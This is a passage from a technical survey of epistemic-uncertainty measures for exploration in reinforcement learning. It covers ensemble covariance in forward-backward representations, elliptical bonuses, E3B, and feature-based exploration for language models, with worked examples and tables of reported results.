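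### From a covariance matrix to the variance of a Q-value

The quality of the representation depends on the data, so an exploring agent needs to know where $F$ is still uncertain. Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration*, train an ensemble of $K$ forward networks with a single backward network. Each forward network $F_k$ has its own temporal-difference targets, so disagreement about later states reaches earlier ones. For a given state, action and task vector, the representation covariance is

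$$C = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (F_k - \bar F)(F_k - \bar F)^\top,$$

where $\bar F$ is the average of the members' vectors.

The agent acts on Q-values, not on $F$ itself. Member $k$ predicts the Q-value $F_k \cdot z$, which differs from the ensemble's average by $(F_k - \bar F) \cdot z$. The variance of the Q-value across members is therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}(Q) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big((F_k - \bar F) \cdot z\big)^2 = z^\top C\, z.$$

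Projecting the covariance matrix onto a task vector gives the ordinary variance of point estimates for that task, so the same matrix can be used to compute this variance for every task that the agent might use to judge the same policy.

The lever that leads to one of two rooms, the agent does not know which, shows what the matrix adds. Let $B$ be $(1,0)$ for one room and $(0,1)$ for the other. Without discounting, one ensemble member predicts $F = (1,0)$ and another predicts $F = (0,1)$, so

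$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & -0.25 \\ -0.25 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If only the first room pays a reward of 1, the task vector is $(1,0)$ and the Q-value has a variance of 0.25. This is correct, whereas Successor Uncertainties gave a variance of almost zero. If both rooms pay 1, the task vector is $(1,1)$ and the variance is $0.25 + 0.25 - 2 \times 0.25 = 0$, because every member predicts a value of 1. Adding only the two variances on the diagonal would give 0.5. The covariance is negative because the lever leads to one room or the other but never to both.

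To explore, the agent searches over task vectors for the one whose policy has the most uncertain value in the current state. It uses that policy for 100 steps, then searches again. All the networks train on the new data. Since there is no reward yet, the agent does not have to balance exploration against earning reward.

This rule picks the most uncertain task, which may not be the one that teaches the agent the most. Practising a slightly less uncertain task might also reduce uncertainty about many others. Armengol Urpí and colleagues acknowledge that an efficient method would have to account for such correlations between tasks.

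### Trace, determinant and largest eigenvalue

An agent can also reduce the covariance matrix to one number without choosing a task vector $z$ to project it onto. The trace is the sum of the variances of the entries of $F$. The largest eigenvalue is the largest variance in any single direction, so multiplying it by the squared length of $z$ gives an upper bound on the variance of the Q-value. The determinant is the product of all eigenvalues and measures the volume over which the members' vectors spread.

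The determinant is useless with a small ensemble because it is zero for every input. The members' deviations from their average sum to zero, so the deviations of five members span at most four directions. Armengol Urpí and colleagues use five members and vectors with 50 entries, so at least 46 of the 50 eigenvalues are zero. The determinant could be positive only with at least 51 members.

The trace and the largest eigenvalue can rank inputs wrongly. The table compares two inputs with two-dimensional representations, using task vectors of squared length 2. In the table, diag lists the diagonal entries of a diagonal matrix.

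| Covariance matrix | Trace | Largest eigenvalue | Determinant | Variance of Q, $z = (0, \sqrt2)$ | Variance of Q, $z = (\sqrt2, 0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(9, 0.01) | 9.01 | 9 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 18 |
| diag(0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

For $z = (0, \sqrt2)$, the trace is nine times as large for diag(9, 0.01), although the Q-value under that matrix is fifty times less uncertain, because the members disagree strongly only about a component that has no effect on this task. For $z = (\sqrt2, 0)$, the trace gives the right order and the determinant gives the wrong one. The right order differs between the two tasks, so a summary that ignores the task cannot be right for both.

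The trace would equal the average of $z^\top C z$ over tasks if $F$ did not depend on $z$ and task vectors were drawn uniformly from those with squared length $d$. By symmetry, each squared entry of $z$ would then average 1, and each product of two different entries would average 0. In the table, the two tasks have variances of 0.02 and 18 for diag(9, 0.01), which average to 9.01, the trace of that matrix.

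In a forward-backward representation, however, $F$ does depend on $z$. Touati and colleagues explain that $F(s,a,z) \cdot z'$ is the value of policy $\pi_z$ on another task $z'$. The trace at $z$ therefore averages the uncertainty about the value of $\pi_z$ over all tasks, but the agent will use $\pi_z$ only for task $z$. Their training also includes a loss that concentrates on the case $z' = z$. After such training, the trace may consist mostly of disagreement about combinations of policy and task that had little weight in training and that the agent never uses.

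The average would be exact for one-step forward-backward learning, a simpler method proposed in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026). Its forward network predicts the future under the fixed policy that collected the data, so it does not take $z$ as an input. The agent then improves on that policy only once, which may not be enough to reach the best policy for a task. The method's average score was still higher than the standard method's in eight of ten test domains, but several of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

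The projection is also unreliable when the agent searches for the most uncertain task, because the search favours tasks whose variance is overestimated by chance. Suppose the members are independent draws from a normal distribution whose true covariance in 50 dimensions is the identity matrix. Every task vector of squared length 50 then has a true Q-variance of 50. With five members, the trace of $C$ averages 40, spread over at most four eigenvalues, so the largest averages at least 10. The estimated variance of the task vector in that direction would average at least 500, ten times the true value. Choosing the highest estimate among 100 random task vectors would still overstate the variance about threefold. If the tasks' true variances differ by less than this factor, chance can largely determine which task the agent practises.

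### Why the members must share coordinates

All of these calculations assume that the same entry of $F$ means the same thing in every ensemble member. Separately trained representations do not satisfy this assumption. If $R$ is a rotation, then

$$(R F) \cdot (R B) = F \cdot B,$$

so rotating both representations changes no prediction. Touati and Ollivier prove that the problem is broader, since any invertible matrix applied to $B$ can be cancelled by a matching change to $F$ and $z$. Multiplying $B$ by 0.1 and $F$ by 10, for example, would raise the trace a hundredfold. They add a loss that pushes the average of $B B^\top$ over the data towards the identity matrix. This fixes the scale but still allows rotations.

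Suppose two ensemble members have each learned, correctly, that an action leads to one visit to a target state. The first represents the action by $F = (1,0)$ and the target by $B = (1,0)$. The second rotates both vectors by 90 degrees, so it has $F = (0,1)$ and $B = (0,1)$. Both predict $F \cdot B = 1$, so they agree. But their forward vectors and the matrix $C$, with its trace of 0.5, are the same as in the lever example, where the members really did disagree. An agent therefore needs to look at $B$ to tell whether the members make different predictions or only use different axes.

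Armengol Urpí and colleagues solve this by giving all members the same $B$. If two forward vectors $F_1$ and $F_2$ make the same prediction for every target state, then $(F_1 - F_2) \cdot B(s') = 0$ for every $s'$. If the vectors $B(s')$ span all $d$ dimensions, this implies $F_1 = F_2$, so forward vectors that differ must make different predictions for at least one target state. All members can still be rotated together, but this changes neither the trace nor the variance of any Q-value.

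Another way around the problem is to compare quantities that rotations do not affect. *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models* (2023) does this for networks that convert inputs into vectors for use in many tasks. Rotations preserve distances, so the method checks whether an input has the same neighbours in separately trained networks. The paper proves an upper bound on the variance of later predictions for an input that has a reliable neighbour in common across most of the networks. If only one network is available, the method creates ensemble members by slightly changing that network's weights.

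For a known reward function, Q-values are also safe to compare if each member calculates the task vector with its own $B$. In the rotation example, a reward of 1 at the target gives the task vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and both members predict a Q-value of 1. This comparison would also include errors in $B$. But each member would need its own set of policies, because the same behaviour would have a different task vector in each. Armengol Urpí and colleagues regard a full posterior over both $F$ and $B$ as an open problem.

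### What a shared backward network hides

Sharing $B$ makes the forward vectors comparable, but it also gives every member the same errors in $B$, so the members can agree completely and still be wrong. For example, suppose $d = 1$, the data contain two states equally often, and $B$ is 1 for both. A reward function that is 1 in one state and −1 in the other has the task vector $\tfrac12 \times 1 - \tfrac12 \times 1 = 0$. Every ensemble member then predicts a Q-value of 0 for every action, so the variance across members is 0, even if one action leads straight to the reward and another to the penalty. Touati and Ollivier state that, in general, the method treats any reward uncorrelated with $B$ as zero.

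More data would not remove this error. A representation that is exact for every reward function needs as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs in a finite environment, and infinitely many in a continuous one. Zheng and colleagues prove that with fewer dimensions, the error in the predicted best Q-value is always arbitrarily large for some reward functions. This is a worst-case result, and Touati and Ollivier show that far fewer dimensions can suffice for a limited set of tasks, such as two for reaching any position on a ring.

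*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound on the loss in value, with one part for the successor measure's failure to factorize into $d$ dimensions and another for the difference between the learned $F$ and $B$ and the best possible ones. Disagreement between forward networks can reflect at most the errors in $F$. In a grid of four rooms with 104 states, where the researchers could calculate every term, the failure to factorize was the larger part. It shrank as $d$ grew, while the error in the learned vectors increased. The experiment used complete knowledge of the grid, so it leaves out the errors from missing data that an ensemble is meant to detect, and the balance could be different with less data.

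The method can also fail to settle on the right $F$ when the agent has nothing left to discover about the environment. The forward network determines the policy, which in turn determines what the forward network should predict. Zheng and colleagues trained a forward-backward representation on a three-state environment, using the exact successor measure instead of samples. After 100,000 training steps, its prediction error was about 0.04. With a fixed policy, the error fell to $10^{-7}$ or less. Such errors add disagreement that exploration cannot remove if they differ between ensemble members, but the covariance does not reveal errors that all members share.

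### Exploring by the matrix or by the Q-value

Armengol Urpí and colleagues tested their method on 15 tasks in five domains of the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies. The domains were a two-legged walker, a running cheetah, a one-legged hopper, a four-legged robot and a point moving through a maze of four rooms. The vectors had 50 entries, or 100 in the maze, and they ran each method ten times. After every 100,000 steps of exploration, they revealed the reward functions, calculated a task vector for each and measured the return without further training.

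In every domain, agents that chose the task vector with the largest Q-variance needed less data to reach a given return than agents that chose task vectors at random, and their final returns were similar or better. The advantage was small for the cheetah, where random tasks already led to good exploration. Taking random actions did much worse than following the policies of random tasks. Choosing a new task vector every 100 steps was better than keeping one for a whole episode, though the difference was clear only in the hopper and maze domains.

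The experiments behind these results used some knowledge of the later tasks. Touati and Ollivier had suggested training $B$ only on the state variables that rewards are likely to depend on, and Armengol Urpí and colleagues did so. $B$ encoded only position in the maze, and only forward velocity and angular momentum for the cheetah. The members could therefore disagree only about the future values of those variables. This keeps irrelevant uncertainty out of the matrix if the designer correctly guesses which variables will matter.

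The researchers also compared the trace with the Q-variance, though only in the maze and at one point during training. Across task vectors, a linear fit on the trace explained 18% of the variation in the Q-variance ($R^2 = 0.18$). Some task vectors had a high Q-variance but a low trace. The weak relation fits the algebra, because the Q-variance depends on one direction out of 100 and the trace depends on all of them.

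An agent that explored by the trace nevertheless achieved similar returns to one that explored by the Q-variance. One likely reason is that both agents choose from the same set of policies, each pursuing some task, so both collect varied and purposeful data. The evaluation also averages over several tasks, which suits the trace. The experiment supports using disagreement between forward networks to guide exploration, but it gives no reason to prefer the full matrix to the variance of one number. The researchers did not test exploration by the largest eigenvalue.

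Later work suggests that an agent may not need the ensemble. Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, train a forward-backward representation on a simulated four-legged robot and choose target states that the robot has rarely visited. The task vector for reaching a state $s$ is $B(s)$. They estimate how often the robot visits each state from the state variables rather than from $B$, partly because $B$ keeps changing during training. The same drift affects the ensemble method, where covariance matrices from early and later in training use different coordinates.

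On 17 tasks that required the robot to move at a given velocity, their method had the highest average return of those compared. On tasks that required a given body orientation, it did about as well as the best alternative, which chose target states without favouring rare ones. It did worse on small tilts, probably because it spent more of its time on extreme ones. The robot then performed the learned behaviours in the real world without further training. The comparison left out the ensemble method, so it doesn't show whether counting visits is better than measuring disagreement. Hu and colleagues counted visits in only two or three chosen state variables and note that density estimates become less accurate in more dimensions.

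### Projecting onto the action instead of the task

A projection is useful only if the number it produces is relevant to the agent's decisions. A method for imitation learning, in which an agent learns from recordings of an expert instead of from rewards, shows what happens when the number is not relevant. The simplest approach to imitation learning, behaviour cloning, trains a network to predict the expert's action in each state. A small error can take the agent to a state that the expert never visited, where the network predicts less accurately and the agent makes further errors.

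Disagreement-regularized imitation learning uses an ensemble of cloned policies to keep the agent near familiar states. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (Petrazzini and Antonelo, 2026) applies it to CarRacing, a game in which the agent drives a car using images as input. The action has two entries between −1 and 1, one for steering and one for braking or accelerating.

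1. Train five clones, each on its own bootstrap sample of the recordings.
2. In each state, calculate the covariance matrix $\Sigma(s)$ of the actions that the clones predict.
3. Score an action $a$ by $u(s,a) = a^\top \Sigma(s)\, a$.
4. Set a threshold that 98% of the expert's own actions stay below.
5. Train the agent by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for scores up to the threshold and −1 for scores above it, alternating with further behaviour cloning.

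The score has the same form as the variance of a Q-value, with the action in place of the task vector. But a Q-value is an inner product with $z$, whereas the inner product of the agent's action with a clone's action is not used in driving. Suppose two clones predict the actions $(-0.8, 0.2)$ and $(0.8, 0.2)$ at an unfamiliar bend. Both predict gentle acceleration but opposite steering. The variance is 0.64 for steering and 0 for acceleration, which gives the following scores.

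| Agent's action | Steering | Acceleration | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full acceleration straight ahead | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Slight turn | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0064 |
| Turn as one clone predicts | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.41 |

A zero action always scores zero, however much the clones disagree. Driving straight ahead at full acceleration also scores zero here, although neither clone outputs that action. The highest score goes to an action that one of the clones does output. Dividing by the squared length of the action would remove the effect of its size, but the score in the second row would still be zero. The trace of $\Sigma$ would be 0.64 for all four actions and would mark the state itself as unfamiliar. Petrazzini and Antonelo state that the score depends on both the direction and the size of the action, but they did not compare it with a score that avoids this dependence.

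Their experiments varied the number of recordings and the expert that produced them. One expert sampled actions from a normal distribution, and the game clipped those outside the allowed range. The other used a beta distribution, which produces only allowed actions. Each agent also used one of these two kinds of distribution. The table gives the best average score over 100 tracks for either kind of agent, with actions sampled from the agent's distribution. The experts averaged 897 and 913.

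| Expert and recordings | Behaviour cloning | With disagreement reward, best stage | With disagreement reward, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped actions, 1 | 216 | 348 | 143 |
| Clipped actions, 20 | 758 | 802 | 241 |
| Bounded actions, 1 | 161 | 341 | 184 |
| Bounded actions, 20 | 794 | 738 | 267 |

The disagreement reward helped most when there was only one recording. However, the researchers used the true game score to find the best stage of training, and an agent that learns only from recordings would not normally have that score. By the end of training, the agents had lost most of their ability, and in three of the four settings they were worse than simple clones. Each setting had only one training run, so the differences between the tracks do not show how much the results would vary across repeated runs.

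For agents with a beta distribution, the disagreement reward was 1 at almost every step, even when the car was driving badly or had left the track. The reward therefore gave the agents almost no information about which actions to avoid, while reinforcement learning kept changing their policies. Petrazzini and Antonelo attribute the agents' decline to this combination.

The form of the score probably contributes to the constant reward. Experts often accelerate or steer hard, and their large actions raise the threshold, so gentler actions stay below it even where the clones disagree. The other agents often sampled actions outside the allowed range. If the method scores these before clipping, an action twice the allowed size counts four times as much as one at the limit, so some of their negative rewards may reflect large actions rather than unfamiliar states. The score cannot be the only cause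 of the decline, because agents whose reward varied also got worse. Larger ensembles, wider networks and changes to the reward did not prevent the decline.

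## The covariance of one network's features over past data

An agent can also estimate epistemic uncertainty without an ensemble by using the feature covariance, a matrix that summarizes the feature vectors one network has assigned to past data. This matrix has the same shape as the representation covariance, but large values in it generally indicate less uncertainty rather than more.

| | Representation covariance $C$ | Feature covariance |
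|---|---|---|
| What the sum runs over | Ensemble members, for one input | Past data, for one network |
| Meaning of a large value in some direction | The members disagree | The agent has a lot of data |
| Variance of a prediction | $z^\top C\, z$ | Grows as the matrix shrinks |

Despite its name, the feature covariance is computed without subtracting the mean. It is also not divided by the number of data points, so it keeps growing as data arrive.

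### From linear regression to visit counts

Suppose a network converts each input into a feature vector $\phi$, and the expected outcome is $\phi \cdot w$ for unknown weights $w$. Bayesian linear regression, which Successor Uncertainties applies to rewards, treats the weights as uncertain and the features as given. Applied to the last hidden layer of a trained network, the method is known as a Bayesian last layer. If each weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$, and outcomes have normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the negative logarithm of the posterior is, up to a constant,

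$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i - \phi_i \cdot w)^2 + \frac{1}{2\tau^2}\lVert w \rVert^2.$$

The part that is quadratic in $w$ is $\tfrac12 w^\top \big(\tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i \phi_i\phi_i^\top + \tfrac{1}{\tau^2} I\big)\, w$. For a normal distribution, the matrix in brackets is the inverse of the covariance. With the regularizer $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$, the posterior covariance of the weights is therefore $\sigma^2 \Lambda^{-1}$, and the variance of the prediction for an input $\phi$ is $\sigma^2\, b(\phi)$, where

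$$\Lambda = \lambda I + \sum_i \phi_i \phi_i^\top, \qquad b(\phi) = \phi^\top \Lambda^{-1} \phi.$$

The quantity $b$ is called the elliptical bonus because it is constant on ellipses. It is the ratio of epistemic variance to noise variance, so one observation reduces the entropy of the agent's belief by $\tfrac12 \log(1+b)$. Some methods use its square root, which is proportional to the epistemic standard deviation.

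If every state has its own feature, $\phi$ is 1 in one entry and 0 in all others. The matrix $\Lambda$ is then diagonal, and a state with $n$ visits has a bonus of $1/(n+\lambda)$. For small $\lambda$, the bonus is about $1/n$, and its square root shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, the rate that Ma and Lee's guarantees require.

Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and an agent has seen the features $(1,0)$ 99 times and $(0,1)$ once. Then $\Lambda$ has 100 and 2 on its diagonal.

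| Features of the input | Bonus | Expected information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| (3, 0) | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

A second visit to $(0,1)$ would lower its bonus from 0.5 to 0.33. The last two rows show that the bonus does not measure how close an input is to past data. The agent has never seen $(0,0)$, but every choice of weights predicts 0 there, so the agent has nothing to learn from that input. Osband and colleagues show that a bonus based on the density of past inputs can be unrelated to uncertainty about the reward, even in a linear problem.

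### What the matrix leaves out

Suppose the agent reaches a state it has never visited, and its encoder (the part of the network that computes features) maps this state to $(1,0)$. The bonus is still 0.01. The matrix measures how well past data cover the directions of feature space, so it does not capture any difference that the encoder discards. The observed outcomes $y_i$ do not appear in the matrix, so it also cannot show whether a linear function of the features can predict them correctly.

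These omissions are harmless if the features are fixed and correct, meaning that the expected outcome is exactly linear in them. Two states with the same features then have the same expected outcome, so 99 observations of one are equally informative about the other. The outcomes affect only the part of the formula that is linear in $w$, which determines the posterior mean. When the noise variance is known, a surprising reward changes the estimate but not its precision, so the agent can compute the bonus before it receives any reward.

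Some environments do have correct features. In *Model-free Representation Learning and Exploration in Low-rank MDPs*, Modi, Chen and colleagues (2021) study environments in which each transition probability is an inner product, $P(s' \mid s,a) = \phi^*(s,a) \cdot \mu^*(s')$. The expected value of any function of the next state is then linear in $\phi^*$. An agent that knows $\phi^*$ can use existing methods to explore efficiently. They prove that an agent can also find $\phi^*$ among a set of candidates while it explores, but the simplest of their bounds on the data required grows with the 11th power of the number of features and the 14th power of the number of actions. These are upper bounds, so an agent may need much less data. There is no comparable guarantee for the features of an ordinary neural network.

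### When the features are learned

A network may give two states the same features if its training data never required it to separate them. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) examines feature collapse, in which unfamiliar inputs get the same features as training data. The networks it studies feed learned features into a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. Their training loss includes the logarithm of a determinant that shrinks as the features of different inputs line up, so training encourages collapse.

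One such network classified 93.6% of photographs of animals and vehicles correctly. But it assigned more uncertainty to unfamiliar images of house numbers than to familiar photographs only 49.8% of the time, which is no better than chance. A version whose encoder had to roughly preserve distances between inputs did so 95.9% of the time. The two versions also used different network architectures, so the constraint may not explain the whole improvement.

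Using a fixed number of features causes a related problem. Once the data cover every direction in feature space, $b$ is small for all inputs of ordinary length, however unfamiliar they are. Van Amersfoort and colleagues show this for a method that uses a fixed set of random features. In a gap in the training data, the method's uncertainty was high after 1,000 data points, but after a million it was as low as it was near the data.

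A Bayesian last layer also treats the earlier layers as known, even though they were also learned from limited data. *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* (Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues, 2026) adds some of the missing uncertainty by approximating the gradients of the earlier layers as a linear function $M\phi$ of the last layer's features. This changes the prior covariance of the weights from $I$ to $I + M^\top M$, and the paper proves that the resulting variance is never lower than the standard one. If $M^\top M = 3I$ in the example, the variance for $(0,1)$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, while the variance for $(1,0)$ stays at 0.01. The correction depends only on the last layer's features, so the new state that the encoder maps to $(1,0)$ still gets a low variance. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) notes a similar limit for classifiers with a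 Bayesian last layer, which can express uncertainty only around boundaries that are linear in the learned features.

Training also changes what the features mean. If further training swaps the two entries in the example, the state with 99 visits has the features $(0,1)$, and the old matrix gives it a bonus of 0.5. *Neural Linear Bandits* (Zahavy and Mannor, 2019) studied this problem for agents that choose actions by Thompson sampling with a Bayesian last layer. An agent that stores all its data can recompute the matrix after each training phase. But if it stores only the latest 100 observations per action, the new matrix omits everything older, and the agent tries poor actions again after every phase.

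To fix this, they choose a starting matrix for the new features that keeps each stored input's variance as close as possible to what it was before. They also take the starting mean of the weights from the network's last layer. The table gives the total reward over 5,000 choices on three of their ten datasets.

| Dataset | All data stored | Limited storage, no remedy | Limited storage, with remedy |
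|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 10,880 | 7,613 | 10,923 |
| Epileptic | 1,707 | 1,411 | 1,717 |
| Smartphones | 3,644 | 2,852 | 2,660 |

The remedy helped on eight datasets, but not on Smartphones. Zahavy and Mannor show that it can be exact if both the old and new features are correct, but acknowledge that an agent with correct features would have little reason to learn new ones. Nabati, Zahavy and Mannor later developed a fully online version in *Online Limited Memory Neural-Linear Bandits with Likelihood Matching* (2021).

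### An ensemble of linear heads

An ensemble can avoid these faults only if its members learn different features. Suppose they all share one fixed encoder and differ only in their last layers, called linear heads. Osband and colleagues proved that, for linear models, a head is an exact draw from the posterior if it is anchored to its own draw from the prior and trained on perturbed labels. The expected variance of such heads' predictions is therefore $\sigma^2 b(\phi)$. The elliptical bonus formula gives this value exactly, whereas an ensemble of five heads estimates it with a relative standard error of 71%.

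Heads can still save computation when there are too many features to store $\Lambda$. The bonus formula does not contain the outcomes, so *Anti-Concentrated Confidence Bonuses for Scalable Exploration* (Ash, Zhang et al., 2021) trains heads to predict random numbers instead of rewards. For a linear model, the expected square of such a head's prediction is $b(\phi)$, and the method uses the largest squared prediction among the heads as the bonus. It takes the features from a slowly changing copy of the policy network, which limits drift. On Atari games, the method was often competitive with other exploration bonuses.

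An agent that follows one head at a time, as in Thompson sampling, may need many heads. According to *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (2026), worst-case regret grows in proportion to time if there are fewer than half as many heads as features, so an agent with 512 features needs at least 256 heads to avoid this.

An ensemble whose members have separate encoders can reveal uncertainty about the features themselves, which the covariance matrix misses. Suppose all members have learned that familiar inputs are worth 2 or 5, depending on their type. If one member's encoder treats a new state as the first type and another's treats it as the second, they predict 2 and 5, with a variance of 2.25. But if every encoder discards the same distinction and treats the new state as the same type, the members agree, and the ensemble misses this uncertainty too.

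### E3B and the choice of encoder

*Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (Henaff, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced E3B for environments that change between episodes, such as randomly generated game levels. Earlier methods for this setting included a term that counts how often the agent has seen the exact same observation in the current episode. When the researchers removed this term from three of these methods, all three failed to learn a grid task. Such counts are useless if every observation is unique. Observations are unique in MiniHack, a set of tasks based on the game NetHack, because they include a clock.

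E3B replaces the count with the elliptical bonus, using $\lambda = 0.1$ and feature vectors with between 256 and 1,024 entries, and starts a new matrix in each episode. If every state had its own feature, the bonus would be 10 on the first visit, 0.91 on the second and 0.48 on the third, so E3B mainly rewards reaching something new. In the published algorithm, the encoder changes only between episodes, so one matrix never mixes features from different versions of the encoder. Because the matrix restarts, a room the agent has seen in a thousand earlier episodes counts as new again, so the bonus measures novelty within an episode rather than how much the agent has learned over its whole training.

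The encoder learns through an inverse dynamics model, a second network that predicts the agent's action from the features of the states before and after it. The encoder can discard anything that doesn't help with this prediction, such as the clock. This is intended, because most differences between observations are irrelevant to the task. On MiniHack, E3B performed significantly worse with a random encoder, with the policy network's encoder, or with one matrix for the agent's whole lifetime.

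E3B had the best overall results on 16 MiniHack tasks. A rival method that counted the agent's positions did very well on the nine navigation tasks but failed on the seven that required skills such as using magical objects. Counting the game's text messages instead reversed this pattern. E3B did well on both groups without the designer having to choose what to count. In photorealistic simulations of houses, with no reward other than the bonus, it explored significantly more of unfamiliar houses than random network distillation and two other methods.

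But an encoder can also keep irrelevant information. The full version of the skill tasks has 78 actions, and many of them only produce a message, such as the unique reply to trying to pay when there is no shopkeeper. E3B and every other method tested failed on this version. Henaff and colleagues suspect that the encoder kept the messages because they reveal the action, so the agent could collect bonuses by trying pointless actions. The reported results come from tasks restricted to useful actions.

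The benefit of E3B depends on the task. In one task from *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026), agents had to remember a cue. With one type of recurrent network, success rates were between 0.48 and 0.52 without a bonus and between 0.75 and 1.00 with E3B. An agent without memory reached only the chance rate of 0.5, even with the bonus. On another task, the bonus made no difference.

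### Choosing among a language model's answers

A pre-trained language model already has detailed features, so an agent built on one does not need to train an encoder. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) uses these features to find a correct answer with as few checks as possible.

1. Sample a large pool of answers to one question.
2. For each answer, average the model's last-layer activations over all its tokens, and reduce the result to 512 entries by a random projection.
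3. Pick one answer at random, then repeatedly pick the answer with the largest elliptical bonus given those already picked.
4. Check the picked answers, for example by running a program's tests.

The model doesn't change during this process, so the features cannot drift. With Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, the method used checks over 50% more efficiently than random picking on four sets of mathematics and programming problems. For protein sequences, which were scored by software rather than tested in a laboratory, it reduced the average number of checks before the first plausible sequence from 240 to 6.7. It doesn't save computation, because it still has to generate the whole pool.

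The benefit depends on the quality of the features. Stronger models almost always gained, while the weakest gained nothing or did worse. The method also failed to help when the researchers raised the sampling temperature, which makes answers more random. They suspect that incoherent answers look novel in feature space without being more likely to be correct. The bonus contains no information about correctness, so it cannot distinguish novel answers that are incoherent from novel answers that are correct.

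Tuyls and colleagues also added the bonus to the reward in reinforcement learning. Because the model's features change during this training, the method builds a new matrix for each group of answers to a question. The matrix includes the answer being scored, which keeps the bonus between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 1$ and feature vectors of length 1, an answer whose features are perpendicular to all others gets 0.5, while two identical answers get 0.33 each. As in E3B, the bonus measures variety within a group, not what the model has learned over time.

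On AIME 2024, a mathematics contest with 30 questions, a model trained with the bonus was as likely to give at least one correct answer in 80 attempts as a model trained without it was in 256. When allowed many attempts, the model did worse after ordinary reinforcement learning than before it, and the bonus prevented this. A rival method that rewards unlikely correct answers did slightly better than the bonus on AIME with fewer than 64 attempts.

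### Exploration for human feedback

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, keep one matrix $V$ throughout training. In their method, DEPO, a language model writes two answers to a prompt, a judge picks the better one, and the model trains on the result. In most of the experiments, the judge was another model trained to predict human preferences. A comparison gives information only about the difference between two rewards, so the feature vector is the difference between the answers' features, $\psi = \phi(x,y) - \phi(x,y')$. The bonus is proportional to $\sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1}\psi}$, where $V = \lambda I + \sum_i \psi_i\psi_i^\top$, so it is almost zero when the two answers have nearly the same features.

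The features come from a frozen copy of the starting model, so they do not drift, but they also never improve. The method's regret bound assumes that the true reward is exactly linear in these features, which the training does not ensure.

The matrix $V$ also gives every comparison equal weight. The usual normal approximation to the posterior instead weights each comparison of two answers by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted chance that the first answer wins. This weight is 0.25 when $p$ is 50% and about 0.01 when $p$ is 99%. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes reward models that use this approximation. Their covariance depends on the fitted parameters, so the whole sum must be recomputed whenever those parameters change.

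The table compares DEPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which has no exploration bonus, and with whichever of two earlier exploration methods did better on each measure. All figures are percentages after three rounds of training. The first four rows are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the last three for a 7-billion-parameter coding model.

| Measure | DPO | Better earlier method | DEPO |
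|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, prompts like those in training | 72.5 | 73.2 | 74.1 |
| Win rate, general prompts | 91.2 | 92.4 | 92.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general instructions) | 36.1 | 40.1 | 41.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 77.4 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, easy | 57.6 | 58.4 | 62.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, medium | 14.5 | 15.2 | 18.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 8.7 | 9.4 | 9.7 |

DEPO's lead over the earlier methods is small in the first four rows, where most of the reported standard deviations are about half a percentage point. The lead is larger on easy and medium programming problems.

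It is unclear how much of this lead comes from the matrix. DEPO rescales the bonus to keep its typical size at 0.02, so it does not shrink as data accumulate, as it otherwise would. The training objective adds the bonus to a number inside a sigmoid, where it only changes how strongly each stored answer affects the update. If that number is −1, because the model has become less likely to give the answer, a bonus of 0.02 increases the answer's influence by about 1%, and a bonus ten times as large by 9%. The main ablations vary the size of the bonus and the weight of the whole exploration term, but do not remove the bonus alone.

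Zhang and colleagues also report that DEPO's comparisons cover feature space more evenly than those of the other methods, but two of their figures conflict: ten directions contain 59% of the total, and the effective number of directions is 81% of the maximum. By their definition, the effective number can be at most 29 of 512, or about 6%, if the first figure is right.

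## Whether the measures track error and help agents learn

Researchers test measures of epistemic uncertainty by checking whether prediction errors are larger on inputs with higher uncertainty, or whether an agent learns faster when it uses the measure. The two tests can give different results.

Even a perfect measure of uncertainty cannot rank errors perfectly, because it gives the typical size of the error at an input, and the actual error is a single random draw. If errors are normally distributed and their standard deviation is twice as large at one input as at another, the first has the larger error only 70% of the time.

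An agent can also benefit from a measure that ranks errors poorly. An exploration bonus only has to lead the agent to places where it collects data that improve its predictions. Exploring by the trace of the representation covariance worked about as well as exploring by the Q-variance, although the two measures were only weakly related. The benefit may also have little to do with uncertainty, because a bonus that shrinks during training acts as a schedule for exploration, and averaging several networks can improve an agent's decisions.

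### Errors near the training data and far from it

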